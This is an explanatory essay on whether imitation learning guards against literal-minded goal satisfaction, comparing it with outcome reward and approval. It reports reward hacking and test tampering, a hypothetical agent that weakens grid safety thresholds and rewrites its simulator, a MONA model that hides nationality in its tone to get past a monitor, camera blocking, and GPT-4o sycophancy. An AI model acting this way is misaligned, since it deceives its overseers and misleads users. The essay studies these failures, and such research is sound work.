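# How far does imitating humans protect against literal-minded goal satisfaction?

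## What is literal-minded goal satisfaction?

Literal-minded goal satisfaction occurs when a machine meets the goal its designers stated in a way that defeats what they meant. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter as a result. The notes also include a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

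The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known modern name, "perverse instantiation", in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it as meeting a goal's criteria in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". His first example is the goal of making people smile. The programmers have jokes in mind, but the machine paralyzes everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin because that is more efficient. If the programmers foresee this and forbid direct interference with the face, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls the facial muscles. According to an essay on the book from the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, the failure arises because people dismiss some options without noticing, and so never think to forbid them.

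People also use machines to find solutions that nobody had thought of. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* makes this point with the Go program AlphaGo. Its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol astonished everyone, including the program's creators, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. The creators did not intend that move, but it served their purpose, which was to win at Go within the rules. A surprising method is therefore a case of literal-minded goal satisfaction only if it also defeats the purpose. The example matters for imitation because a faithful copy of human players would almost never have made the move.

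Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, makes the same argument as Bostrom using a device that has no mind. The Outcome Pump keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to save their mother from a burning building. The owner cannot enter the word "rescue", so they enter a measurable goal instead, that their mother be as far as possible from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Had the owner ruled out explosions, she would have fallen from a second-story window and broken her neck. The request sounds much safer than it is because a person asked to help would never think of blowing up the building.

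Neither story depends on a failure to understand what people want. Bostrom allows that the machine may know what its programmers meant, but its final goal is still the one they wrote down. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2024 note that the Outcome Pump story is about how much information human values contain, and makes no claim about what an AI could predict or understand. Today's language models can readily explain why nobody wanted paralyzed faces, but that ability helps only if training also directs their behavior toward what people meant.

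A real case occurred in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company's researchers trained a program to play the game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The researchers wanted the program to finish the race quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and they assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

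The points in CoastRunners were a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the designers want. When a system earns a high proxy reward by means its designers did not want, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. The CoastRunners proxy seemed reasonable. DeepMind (2020) describes it as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn, and notes that such rewards can change which behavior is best.

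### Why harder search makes it worse

How strongly a system optimizes for a goal matters as much as how the goal is worded. Suppose the Outcome Pump's owner had asked only for the mother to be outside the building within twenty minutes. Ordinary rescues are far more common than explosions that throw people clear, so in most futures that meet this request, firefighters rescue her. A request for the greatest possible distance from the building would exclude those ordinary rescues.

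*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the same effect in a cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more of an office normally uses more bleach, so bleach consumption is a fair measure of its work. But if the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring the bleach down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

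*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, distinguishes two ways in which optimizing a proxy can miss the goal. In the first, the proxy is an imperfect predictor. Height predicts basketball ability imperfectly, so a coach who picks the tallest players will find them less good, on average, than their height suggested, though the team will still be decent. In the second, called extremal Goodhart, strong selection moves the system into a range where the old correlation no longer exists. This is more dangerous because weak optimization doesn't reveal it. A designer can test a system at low power, see the proxy and the goal rise together, and learn nothing about what happens at higher power.

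More search does not always do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error, and prove that the result depends on how often very large errors occur. If they are rare enough, a very high score still indicates real merit. If they are common relative to real merit, the highest scores come mostly from error, and further optimization becomes useless or harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the worst case, in which the expected value of the true goal falls without limit as selection on the proxy tightens. Designers seldom know which case they are in, because they have never seen the errors that matter.

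Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a harsher conclusion for a system that fully understands its environment and maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Causing a blackout this way takes competence, and an agent acting at random would cause minor disruptions at most.

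Their theorem sets a lower limit on the information designers would have to put into the score to make maximizing it safe. The limit is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes needed in case the first choices are unattainable. For the coding agent, they suggest terabytes for a single outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The proof assumes that one outcome's value carries no information about any other's. A second version relaxes this assumption within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, so the result is better evidence about the direction of the danger than about its size.

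### Three training signals

In its account of CoastRunners, OpenAI proposed alternatives to the game score. The program could learn from demonstrations, and because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, a program that copied them would too. People could also evaluate the program's runs, and even a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Together with the game score, these methods give three training signals: outcome reward, imitation and human approval.

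They are easier to compare on a task closer to how AI is used today. Suppose a developer tells a coding assistant to make a failing test pass. The test checks a date-conversion function and fails for February 29 because the function's leap-year rule is wrong.

Outcome reward is a score for the results of actions. Here the training process runs the test after the assistant finishes and awards a point if the test passes. The assistant can earn the point by correcting the leap-year rule, by adding a line of code that returns the expected answer for that one date, or by changing the test to expect the wrong answer. All three methods earn the same score, so training favors whichever one the assistant can carry out most reliably.

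In approval maximization, an overseer rates each proposed edit without waiting to see its results, and the assistant makes the edit with the highest predicted rating. An attentive overseer will give a low rating to tampering with the test. But the assistant chooses the edit it predicts will look best to the overseer, and a tidy, well-explained patch can look excellent and be wrong. This has happened with language models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites a finding that training on human feedback made incorrect answers more convincing without improving correctness.

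Imitation learning trains the assistant to act as a demonstrator would, meaning the person or people whose behavior it copies. The simplest form, behavior cloning, uses recorded examples to predict the demonstrator's next action and then takes that action. If 99 programmers in 100 would correct the leap-year rule and one would change the test, a perfect imitator changes the test about once in 100 attempts. It also reproduces the programmers' honest mistakes. The argument that imitation is safer starts from the fact that a point for changing the test would not make the imitator change it more often.

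Marklund and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call objectives that score outcomes "consequentialist" and those that evaluate actions directly, such as imitation, "deontological". Approval of single actions also counts as deontological by this test, but optimizing for it still means searching for a maximum, as with outcome reward.

### How language models combine the signals

Language models receive more than one of these signals, in sequence. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next. To produce text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. This is behavior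 cloning applied to writers. It copies what people wrote down, which is only part of what they did. For example, a finished program on the internet seldom comes with a record of how its author debugged it.

The second stage is reward fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further by reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main varieties. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to raise the predicted score. This comes closest to approval, although the score usually covers a whole response and not each step. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, an automatic checker such as a unit test or a math grader supplies the score. This is outcome reward, and a model can exploit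 it with the same tricks that work on the leap-year test.

A reward learned from people is still a proxy for what they want. Van Roy recalls an experiment in which people compared short clips of play from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and a program was then trained on a reward fitted to their choices. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People presumably preferred clips that showed progress toward the key, and the fitted reward ended up giving credit just for being high on the ladder. The program climbed to the top and stayed there. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that such failures persist in more capable systems, including current reasoning models given simple grid-world tasks.

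### Policies and KL divergence

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, though for a coding assistant it is often convenient to treat a whole edit as one action. The base policy is the trusted or imitation-trained policy from which further optimization starts. In reward fine-tuning, it is usually the model just before fine-tuning begins.

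Researchers commonly measure how far a new policy has moved from the base policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

where the sum runs over all actions a. In words: take the ratio of the two probabilities for each action, take its natural logarithm, weight it by how often P chooses the action, and add up the results. The unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

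The order matters because the weights come from P. The base policy here is the imitator from the leap-year example, which corrects the code with probability 0.99 and changes the test with probability 0.01. The table compares it with three possible new policies.

| New policy | KL(new ‖ base) | KL(base ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the test half the time | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |
| Always changes the test | 4.61 nats | infinite |
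| Never changes the test | 0.01 nats | infinite |

If the new policy comes first, the penalty is large for taking up an action that the base policy rarely takes, and infinite for one that it never takes. The penalty for giving up a rare action is almost zero. If the base policy comes first, the penalty is infinite for completely abandoning any action that the base policy ever takes, whether the action was good or bad. The standard formula for human-feedback training, as Wang and colleagues set it out, puts the new policy first in its penalty.

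Pretraining uses the other order. Raising the probability of the tokens people wrote reduces KL(human ‖ model), which weights each behavior by how often people do it. If no programmer ever changed the test but the model did so once in 100 attempts, the difference would add only about 0.01 nats to the training objective, while KL(model ‖ human) would be infinite.

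## Why expect imitation to be safer than approval or reward?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the argument for imitation in blog posts from 2015 and 2016, which are also on the website Arbital. It grew out of his earlier idea of approval maximization. *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 piece on Arbital, proposes a machine that chooses the action a human overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. Christiano expected this machine to fail more gently than one that pursues a goal in the world. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the machine will do careless work and people will probably notice soon, whereas a machine with a badly specified goal has a reason to conceal the problem.

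He was still uneasy about always taking the action with the highest rating, and imitation offered a way to avoid it. The argument is spread over several posts. In outline:

1. A maximizer searches for whatever scores highest, including actions that score high only because the score is wrong.
2. An imitator scores well by resembling a person, so an exploit that no person would use lowers its score.
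3. People rarely do catastrophic things.
4. A good imitator will therefore rarely do them either.

### Searching and copying

Arbital's *In defense of maximization* describes a machine that carries out most of its actions without review, while an overseer inspects a small fraction of them before they happen. The machine always picks the action that would earn the most approval if the overseer inspected it. Approval is used as a proxy for good consequences, and Christiano describes how an action could earn extremely high approval without having good consequences. The overseer might misunderstand the action and believe that its consequences will be impossibly good. The machine might support its proposal with an argument that exploits human weaknesses. In the extreme case, viewing the proposal would compromise the overseer's computer and hand over control of the ratings. An approval maximizer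 searches for these failures, however unlikely they are.

How much this matters depends on how many actions the machine considers. Suppose that one action in a million fools the overseer, who then rates it above every honest action. A machine that considers ten actions at random and takes the one rated highest will almost never come across an action that fools the overseer. With the same overseer, a machine that considers ten million will find about ten such actions and will almost certainly take one of them.

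An imitator is instead scored on whether its actions can pass for a person's. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano sets up imitation as a game. A person and the machine each choose an action for the same situation. An evaluator, a second AI system, sees both actions and guesses which one came from the machine. If the guess is correct, the evaluator gains 1 point and the machine loses 1 point. If it is wrong, the reverse happens. In the full version, the person also tries to act in a way the machine can copy, but this doesn't change the scoring.

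Take the programmers who face the leap-year bug. They correct the code 99 times in 100 and change the test once. Let p be the probability that the machine changes the test, and suppose the evaluator knows both habits. When the two actions match, the evaluator can only guess at random and gains nothing on average. When they differ and p is above 0.01, its best guess is that the machine changed the test. This guess is right with probability p × 0.99 and wrong with probability (1 − p) × 0.01, so the machine's average loss per round is

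p × 0.99 − (1 − p) × 0.01 = p − 0.01

A machine that always changes the test loses 0.99 points per round. One that changes it half the time loses 0.49, and one that changes it once in 100 attempts, as often as the person does, loses nothing. Under outcome reward, all three would receive full reward as long as the test passed. A machine that never changes the test loses 0.01 points, because any tampering must then be the person's work, so the game also rewards copying people's faults.

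The machine in this game is still a maximizer, though, since it looks for the action most likely to mislead the evaluator. If the evaluator has blind spots, training will push the machine toward them, much as it pushes an approval maximizer toward the overseer's blind spots. Plain behavior cloning avoids this problem because it has no evaluator. Its score depends only on the probability the machine gives to actions people actually took.

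To make the evaluator's job in the game easier, Christiano proposes in Arbital's *Imitation and justification* that people give a reason with each action, and that the machine learn to produce both. A Go player might explain that a group of stones is dead, for example. During training, the reasons let the evaluator give a low score to a complicated action that serves no goal a person would claim to have. In real play, the machine still produces a reason with each move but discards it. Christiano concludes that this method keeps most of the advantages of approval while having "a minimal risk of perverse instantiation".

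### Why a copy should rarely cause a catastrophe

According to Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the main attraction of a perfect copy is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano valued the simplicity of this protection, because nobody has to write down what people value or list the disasters to avoid.

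In the imitation game, a person is very unlikely to choose an action with catastrophic consequences, so an evaluator that can recognize such consequences can treat them as evidence that the machine chose the action. Training then steers the machine away from such actions, and the operators can block any action that the evaluator attributes to the machine. This extra protection depends on the evaluator being able to foresee the catastrophe.

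Christiano adds that the person's own decisions are the only part of the process that selects actions for their effects on the outside world. An imitator can still make mistakes, but the coding agent that Marklund and colleagues imagine causes its blackout by searching for actions whose outcomes score highly, and imitation training does not reward that search.

How rare catastrophes would be depends on the quality of the copy. For a single decision, let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the person and the machine give to any set of actions. Then

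P(machine acts catastrophically) ≤ P(person acts catastrophically) + d

Suppose a person would act catastrophically in one decision in a million, and d is 0.001. The inequality then allows the machine to do so in about one decision in a thousand, and nearly all of that risk comes from flaws in the copy. Training would do little to correct these flaws, because a machine that acted catastrophically once in a thousand decisions and otherwise copied people perfectly would lose only about 0.001 points per round in Christiano's game. The "good imitator" in the last step of the argument must therefore accurately copy how rarely people act catastrophically, and a close resemblance on ordinary decisions doesn't establish that it does.

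Christiano himself gave up on a strict guarantee, because a machine that lacks some human ability cannot copy people exactly, and the closest behavior it can manage may be bad. Some researchers still defend the general argument, including Cohen and Hutter (2025) in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

### Christiano's defense of approval

Christiano saw less difference between imitation and approval than the phrase "minimal risk" suggests. In the same post, he wrote that he suspected practical approval systems would not have serious trouble with perverse instantiation. He also wrote that imitation has a large drawback, because copying how a person solves a problem may be harder than solving it. He considered imitation the most straightforward way to attack perverse instantiation, but thought the problem might turn out to be small.

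Christiano's main reason was that approval applies to actions rather than their consequences. In Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump thought experiment, the owner asks for an outcome and the device achieves it by causing a gas explosion. An overseer who had to approve the explosion first would have refused. Deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer would still be possible, but Christiano considered them much less troubling than a search through every possible outcome.

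Actions are also easier to judge than outcomes. According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, judging a whole possible future might require people to learn more than humanity yet knows and to settle what kind of society they want. To judge an action, the overseer needs to know only what the machine knows. Christiano gives the example of a machine that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer has to work out which box is the better bet on the machine's evidence, and to think about it for at least as long as the machine did, but doesn't have to find out where the diamond is.

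Even this may be too much for one person when the machine is very capable, so Christiano gave the overseer help. Other AI systems of similar ability could point out possible misunderstandings and find the strongest objections to a proposal. The overseer could also moderate an argument between two systems with rival proposals. Beforehand, slightly weaker systems could look for flaws in the rating process itself. That step matters most for attacks nobody could undo, such as a proposal that takes over the overseer's computer as soon as it appears on the screen.

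Christiano's most ambitious suggestion was to apply approval to the agent's internal reasoning as well. An agent that only maximizes approval of its actions will find the actions that the overseer overrates and take them. If the overseer must also approve of the agent's steps of reasoning, then a step such as "look for proposals that this person will misread" would earn a low rating, and the agent would not take it. Approval cannot guide every operation, because a program moves data between registers without any check for approval. Christiano hoped that the lowest-level routines would be too weak to outwit the overseer. He said the biggest open question about approval was whether a machine could feasibly be organized this way.

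He had no credible, concrete scenario in which maximizing approval went badly wrong, though he acknowledged that some researchers considered the incentive to manipulate ratings a fatal flaw. He would have been more comfortable with systems that did not use their ingenuity to exploit their users. Nobody could test these judgments on capable systems in 2015, but two pieces of evidence from 2025 are relevant to them.

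### An experiment with short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a form of approval that follows Christiano's closely. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to choose each action for the sake of the present reward plus all later rewards:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA drops the later rewards and replaces them with an approval score, A₁:

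r₁ + A₁

The approval score is an overseer's estimate, made before seeing what happens next, of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer could see how each step would help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or later rewards, though it does have one to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well.

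The experiments compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks that each allowed cheating over more than one step. Both methods received the same rewards and ratings. In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

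After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was cheating consistently. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary model, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. Gemini already wrote good code, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. This artificial feature of the setup may have affected the results.

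The loan task is a better model of deception. The language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. The researchers invented the applications so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

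The model scored higher than that with ordinary training, even though a monitor that read the summaries found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same income and expenses more doubtfully if the applicant was English. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the switch.

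The third task used a simple simulated grid and no language model. An agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in only one box. With a long planning horizon, it blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in only one, provided the approval was reasonably accurate. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA removed this behavior.

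One variation tests Christiano's main reason. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a summary's results instead of a rating of the summary itself. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision became the approval. Once approval depended on outcomes, short-sighted training no longer prevented the cheating, because the model learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries.

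An overseer can unintentionally base approval on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who asks a prediction market how useful each summary will be. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without learning about it. In the safest form of approval they describe, overseers ask only whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. This form is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the plan.

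The same work compares MONA with imitation mathematically. Suppose an expert's approval for an action equals the total reward the expert could expect to collect afterward. From any situation, an agent that maximizes the immediate reward plus this approval will collect at least as much reward on average as the expert, while a perfect imitator would collect the same amount. In effect, the MONA agent improves on the expert by one step of search. But the reward in this theorem is the one the designers wrote down, so if it contains errors, the agent can exploit them in that step.

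Single-step cheating is the main gap in MONA's protection. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the stored answer. Because this takes only one action, MONA does nothing to discourage it. A faithful imitator would cheat this way only as often as its demonstrators did. Farquhar and colleagues did not train an imitator on these tasks, so their results favor approval over outcome reward, but the comparison with imitation rests on theory. They also doubt that MONA could produce a move like AlphaGo's move 37, whose merit no human overseer foresaw, and imitation shares this limitation.

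### A flattering update to ChatGPT

A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear, a behavior known as sycophancy, is cheating in a single step. Sycophancy led to the best-known failure of approval in a commercial product. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please people by validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started withdrawing the update the next day.

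The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in general as a model exploiting the quirks of its human evaluators instead of giving better answers, which is what the first step of Christiano's argument predicts.

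OpenAI's pre-release checks failed for a related reason. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. The company had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to judge whether it was ready, so their taste for agreement could mislead it at both stages.

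This is weaker evidence against Christiano's proposal than it first appears. The raters were ordinary users pressing a button. They had no AI assistants to point out objections, and nobody asked them to consider each response at length. The reward also combined several signals, and OpenAI could not say how much each had contributed. The outcome also fits Christiano's expectation that approval would fail gently, since OpenAI noticed within days and reversed the change. But the failure did not require a brilliant deception. It arose from an ordinary rating error, people's liking for praise, in a system that its developers were watching closely.

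An imitator would also flatter, because people flatter each other, but only about as often as the people in its examples do. Rewarding a system for approval can make it flatter increasingly often, for as long as flattery earns better ratings.

### What the argument needs

The argument for imitation depends on three conditions, the first of which is that the trained machine behaves like its demonstrators. Training penalizes an imitator for exploits, but this protects people only if the resemblance holds when the machine is in use, including in situations missing from its examples. The machine also has to match people closely on actions they almost never take.

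The demonstrator must also be benign. People rarely do catastrophic things, but we know this mostly from ordinary people in ordinary circumstances. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post about this proposal, worried that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. A machine might face such circumstances often, for example if it had far more power or speed than any person. And if a person would make a disastrous choice in one decision in a million, a perfect copy that makes a million decisions a day will make about one such choice every day. Developers can choose careful demonstrators for a narrow task, but they have much less control over who wrote the text used to pretrain a language model.

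Finally, nobody may search over the copy's outputs for the ones that score highest. Return to the imitator that changes the failing test once in 100 attempts. Suppose a developer draws 100 outputs from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and that tampering scores higher than an honest correction. The chance that at least one of the outputs tampers with the test, and so wins, is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

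With 500 outputs, it is more than 99 percent. The imitator is the same throughout and every output is something a programmer might have done, so selection alone has turned a rare human fault into the system's normal behavior.

Developers have good reason to add this kind of search. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that much of machine learning already copied people. Translation systems copied human translators, and object-recognition systems copied human labelers. He thought such methods might stop working, and that developers would then replace them or add something to them, but he did not expect them to become dangerous as they grew more powerful. Developers of language models have added reward fine-tuning.

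## What if the machine and the human have different abilities?

The argument for imitation assumes that the machine can act as its demonstrator does. Real machines are usually worse than people at some parts of a task and better at others. Where a machine is worse, it cannot copy people exactly, so its designers have to decide which inexact copy counts as the closest. Where it is better, copying people may waste its ability.

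### A robot that copies only the failures

On Arbital, Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 percent of attempts, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5 percent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

Suppose the designers measure resemblance with KL(robot ‖ human). A robot that always fails gives all its probability to something the person does 5 percent of the time, so

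KL(robot ‖ human) = 1 × ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats

If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, which the person never does, the divergence is infinite. By this measure, the robot imitates the person best by dropping the blocks every time.

This is literal-minded goal satisfaction, where the stated goal is to resemble a person. The robot always behaves the way the person does when they occasionally fail, rather than finding an exploit that no person would use.

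Changing the measure doesn't reliably help. The table compares three robots: one that always fails, one that succeeds as often as the person, but slowly, and one that always succeeds, but slowly. The guessing game is Christiano's, and d is again the largest gap between the person's and the machine's probabilities for any set of actions.

| Measure | Always fails | Slow success 95%, failure 5% | Always slow success |
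|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the person | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| KL(robot ‖ human) | 3.0 nats | infinite | infinite |
| KL(human ‖ robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Average loss per round in the guessing game | 0.95 | 0.9975 | 1 |
| d | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

The robot that always fails has the best score, or ties for it, in every row. Behavior cloning minimizes KL(human ‖ robot), which is infinite for all three robots because none of them ever builds a tower in 3 seconds. If the robot built a fast tower once in a thousand attempts, this measure would be finite, and it would be lowest if the robot failed the other 999 times. Only on d does the useful robot in the middle column score no worse than the useless one. But a value of 0.95 is far too large to limit the risk of catastrophe, since the machine could spend 95 percent of the time acting in ways the person never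 would.

A measure can pick out the right robot if it gives credit for near misses. If the penalty is 0.1 for a slow tower in place of a fast one, and 1 for a collapse in place of a tower or the reverse, then the average penalty per attempt is 0.95 for the robot that always fails, 0.145 for the robot that always succeeds slowly, and only 0.095 for the robot in the middle column. But someone had to decide that a standing tower matters more than speed. A measure that compared arm movements second by second could easily give the opposite result, because a fast success and a fast collapse look the same until the second block. The designers therefore have to write down some of what people value, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

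Christiano concluded that people shouldn't even want a guarantee that an imitator "won't do anything I wouldn't do". The right behavior for this robot is to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. In practice, the robot's behavior will depend on how its training approximates a goal it cannot reach.

### Differences that are hard to see

The evaluator in the block example can easily tell a tower from a heap, but the result in Christiano's second example is harder to judge. A machine has to draw an original picture, and it does so by changing some details of an existing one. The machine needs to look at only one picture to copy it, while the evaluator would have to check every existing picture to rule out a copy. An evaluator comparing this drawing with a person's original one may find nothing wrong with it, and the machine then scores as well as if it had drawn something new.

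An overseer who rates the machine's pictures has the same problem, but may be able to solve it by looking at how the machine made the picture. If the machine consulted a particular painting, the overseer can see which one, though this is much harder if the machine memorized the painting during training. The evaluator in the guessing game cannot have this information, because a record of the machine's computation would reveal which picture the machine made.

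Christiano also considered inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the demonstrator's goal and then trains the machine to pursue it. This could help the slow robot, provided the program infers that the person wants a tower. But a person who always builds a perfect tower quickly doesn't show which imperfections are tolerable, so the machine can't learn how much quality to give up for speed, or whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, shaky one. It would also maximize the inferred goal, including any errors in it. Christiano therefore thought rating the machine's behavior directly was more promising unless somebody solved this problem.

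*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) describes a more dangerous kind of hidden difference. Someone asks a machine for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, and the machine writes one that solves it but also manipulates the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but very hard to test whether it does nothing else. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would avoid the problem, because its programs would have only the properties that the programmer's programs have.

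Whether an inexact copy can be trusted depends on how it differs from the original. If the copy behaved just like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ, Yudkowsky would still trust it not to hide a transmitter in the program. But if all we know is that people can't tell the copy from a person, it could hide anything people can't detect.

Yudkowsky doubts that exact imitation is a realistic goal. Building a Go program that a scholar would mistake for the historical master Shusaku is harder than building one that beats him. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could imitate people exactly would need all their abilities on top of its own, so it would be powerful enough to be dangerous before imitation had made it safe. In his replies, Christiano agreed that nobody can rely on perfect imitation. He hoped to have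 a smarter overseer examine how the machine reached its decisions.

### Meeting halfway

If the machine cannot copy how a person normally does a task, the person can do it in a way the machine can copy. The full version of Christiano's guessing game, on Arbital, works this way. He calls the human Hugh, the machine Arthur and the evaluator Eva. Hugh tries to look like Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

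In the block example, Hugh starts by building a tower in 3 seconds, and Eva learns that Hugh builds the fast towers. He then slows down to 10 seconds. Arthur can also build a tower in 10 seconds, and once it does, Eva can only guess which of them built it. Dropping the blocks is now a losing strategy for Arthur, because Hugh never drops them, so Eva will identify Arthur every time.

Arthur can learn from the game only what Christiano calls the intersection of his and Hugh's abilities, which may be much weaker than either player's own abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. More precisely, training gets stuck when Eva can divide the ways of doing a task into two groups, one for Hugh and one for Arthur, such that neither can find a way in the other's group. So Arthur cannot learn from the game to do anything Hugh is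 unable to do.

Hugh and Eva also have hard jobs in this game. Hugh has to understand how Eva tells him apart from the machine, so he must be able to follow her judgments. Finding a method the machine can also use may be harder for him than doing the task. Eva has to recognize success when she sees it, so the game doesn't help with the plagiarized picture.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* shows what can happen without Hugh's cooperation. Its example uses a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in which a program learns to tell an expert from the machine, the machine trains to pass as the expert, and the two steps repeat. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. The program may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The machine then concentrates on trying to collect stars and can end up with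 very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score by other means. To fix this, the person stops collecting stars and the program looks for a different rule.

Engineers have tried similar ideas with a program as the teacher. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a 2012 algorithm that replaces the expert's best action with a "hope action", one that is easier for the learner and not much worse. In the experiments of Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, the teacher knows where every obstacle is and the student has only a camera. The teacher is trained to maximize

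reward − KL(teacher ‖ student)

so it loses points wherever the student would act differently.

One test used a maze of paths through lava, where the student could not tell path from lava. An ordinary teacher took the shortcut through the maze, and students who copied it failed. With the penalty, the teacher walked around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run. In a simulated flying task, the teacher learned to point the drone's camera in the direction of flight so that the student could see what was ahead.

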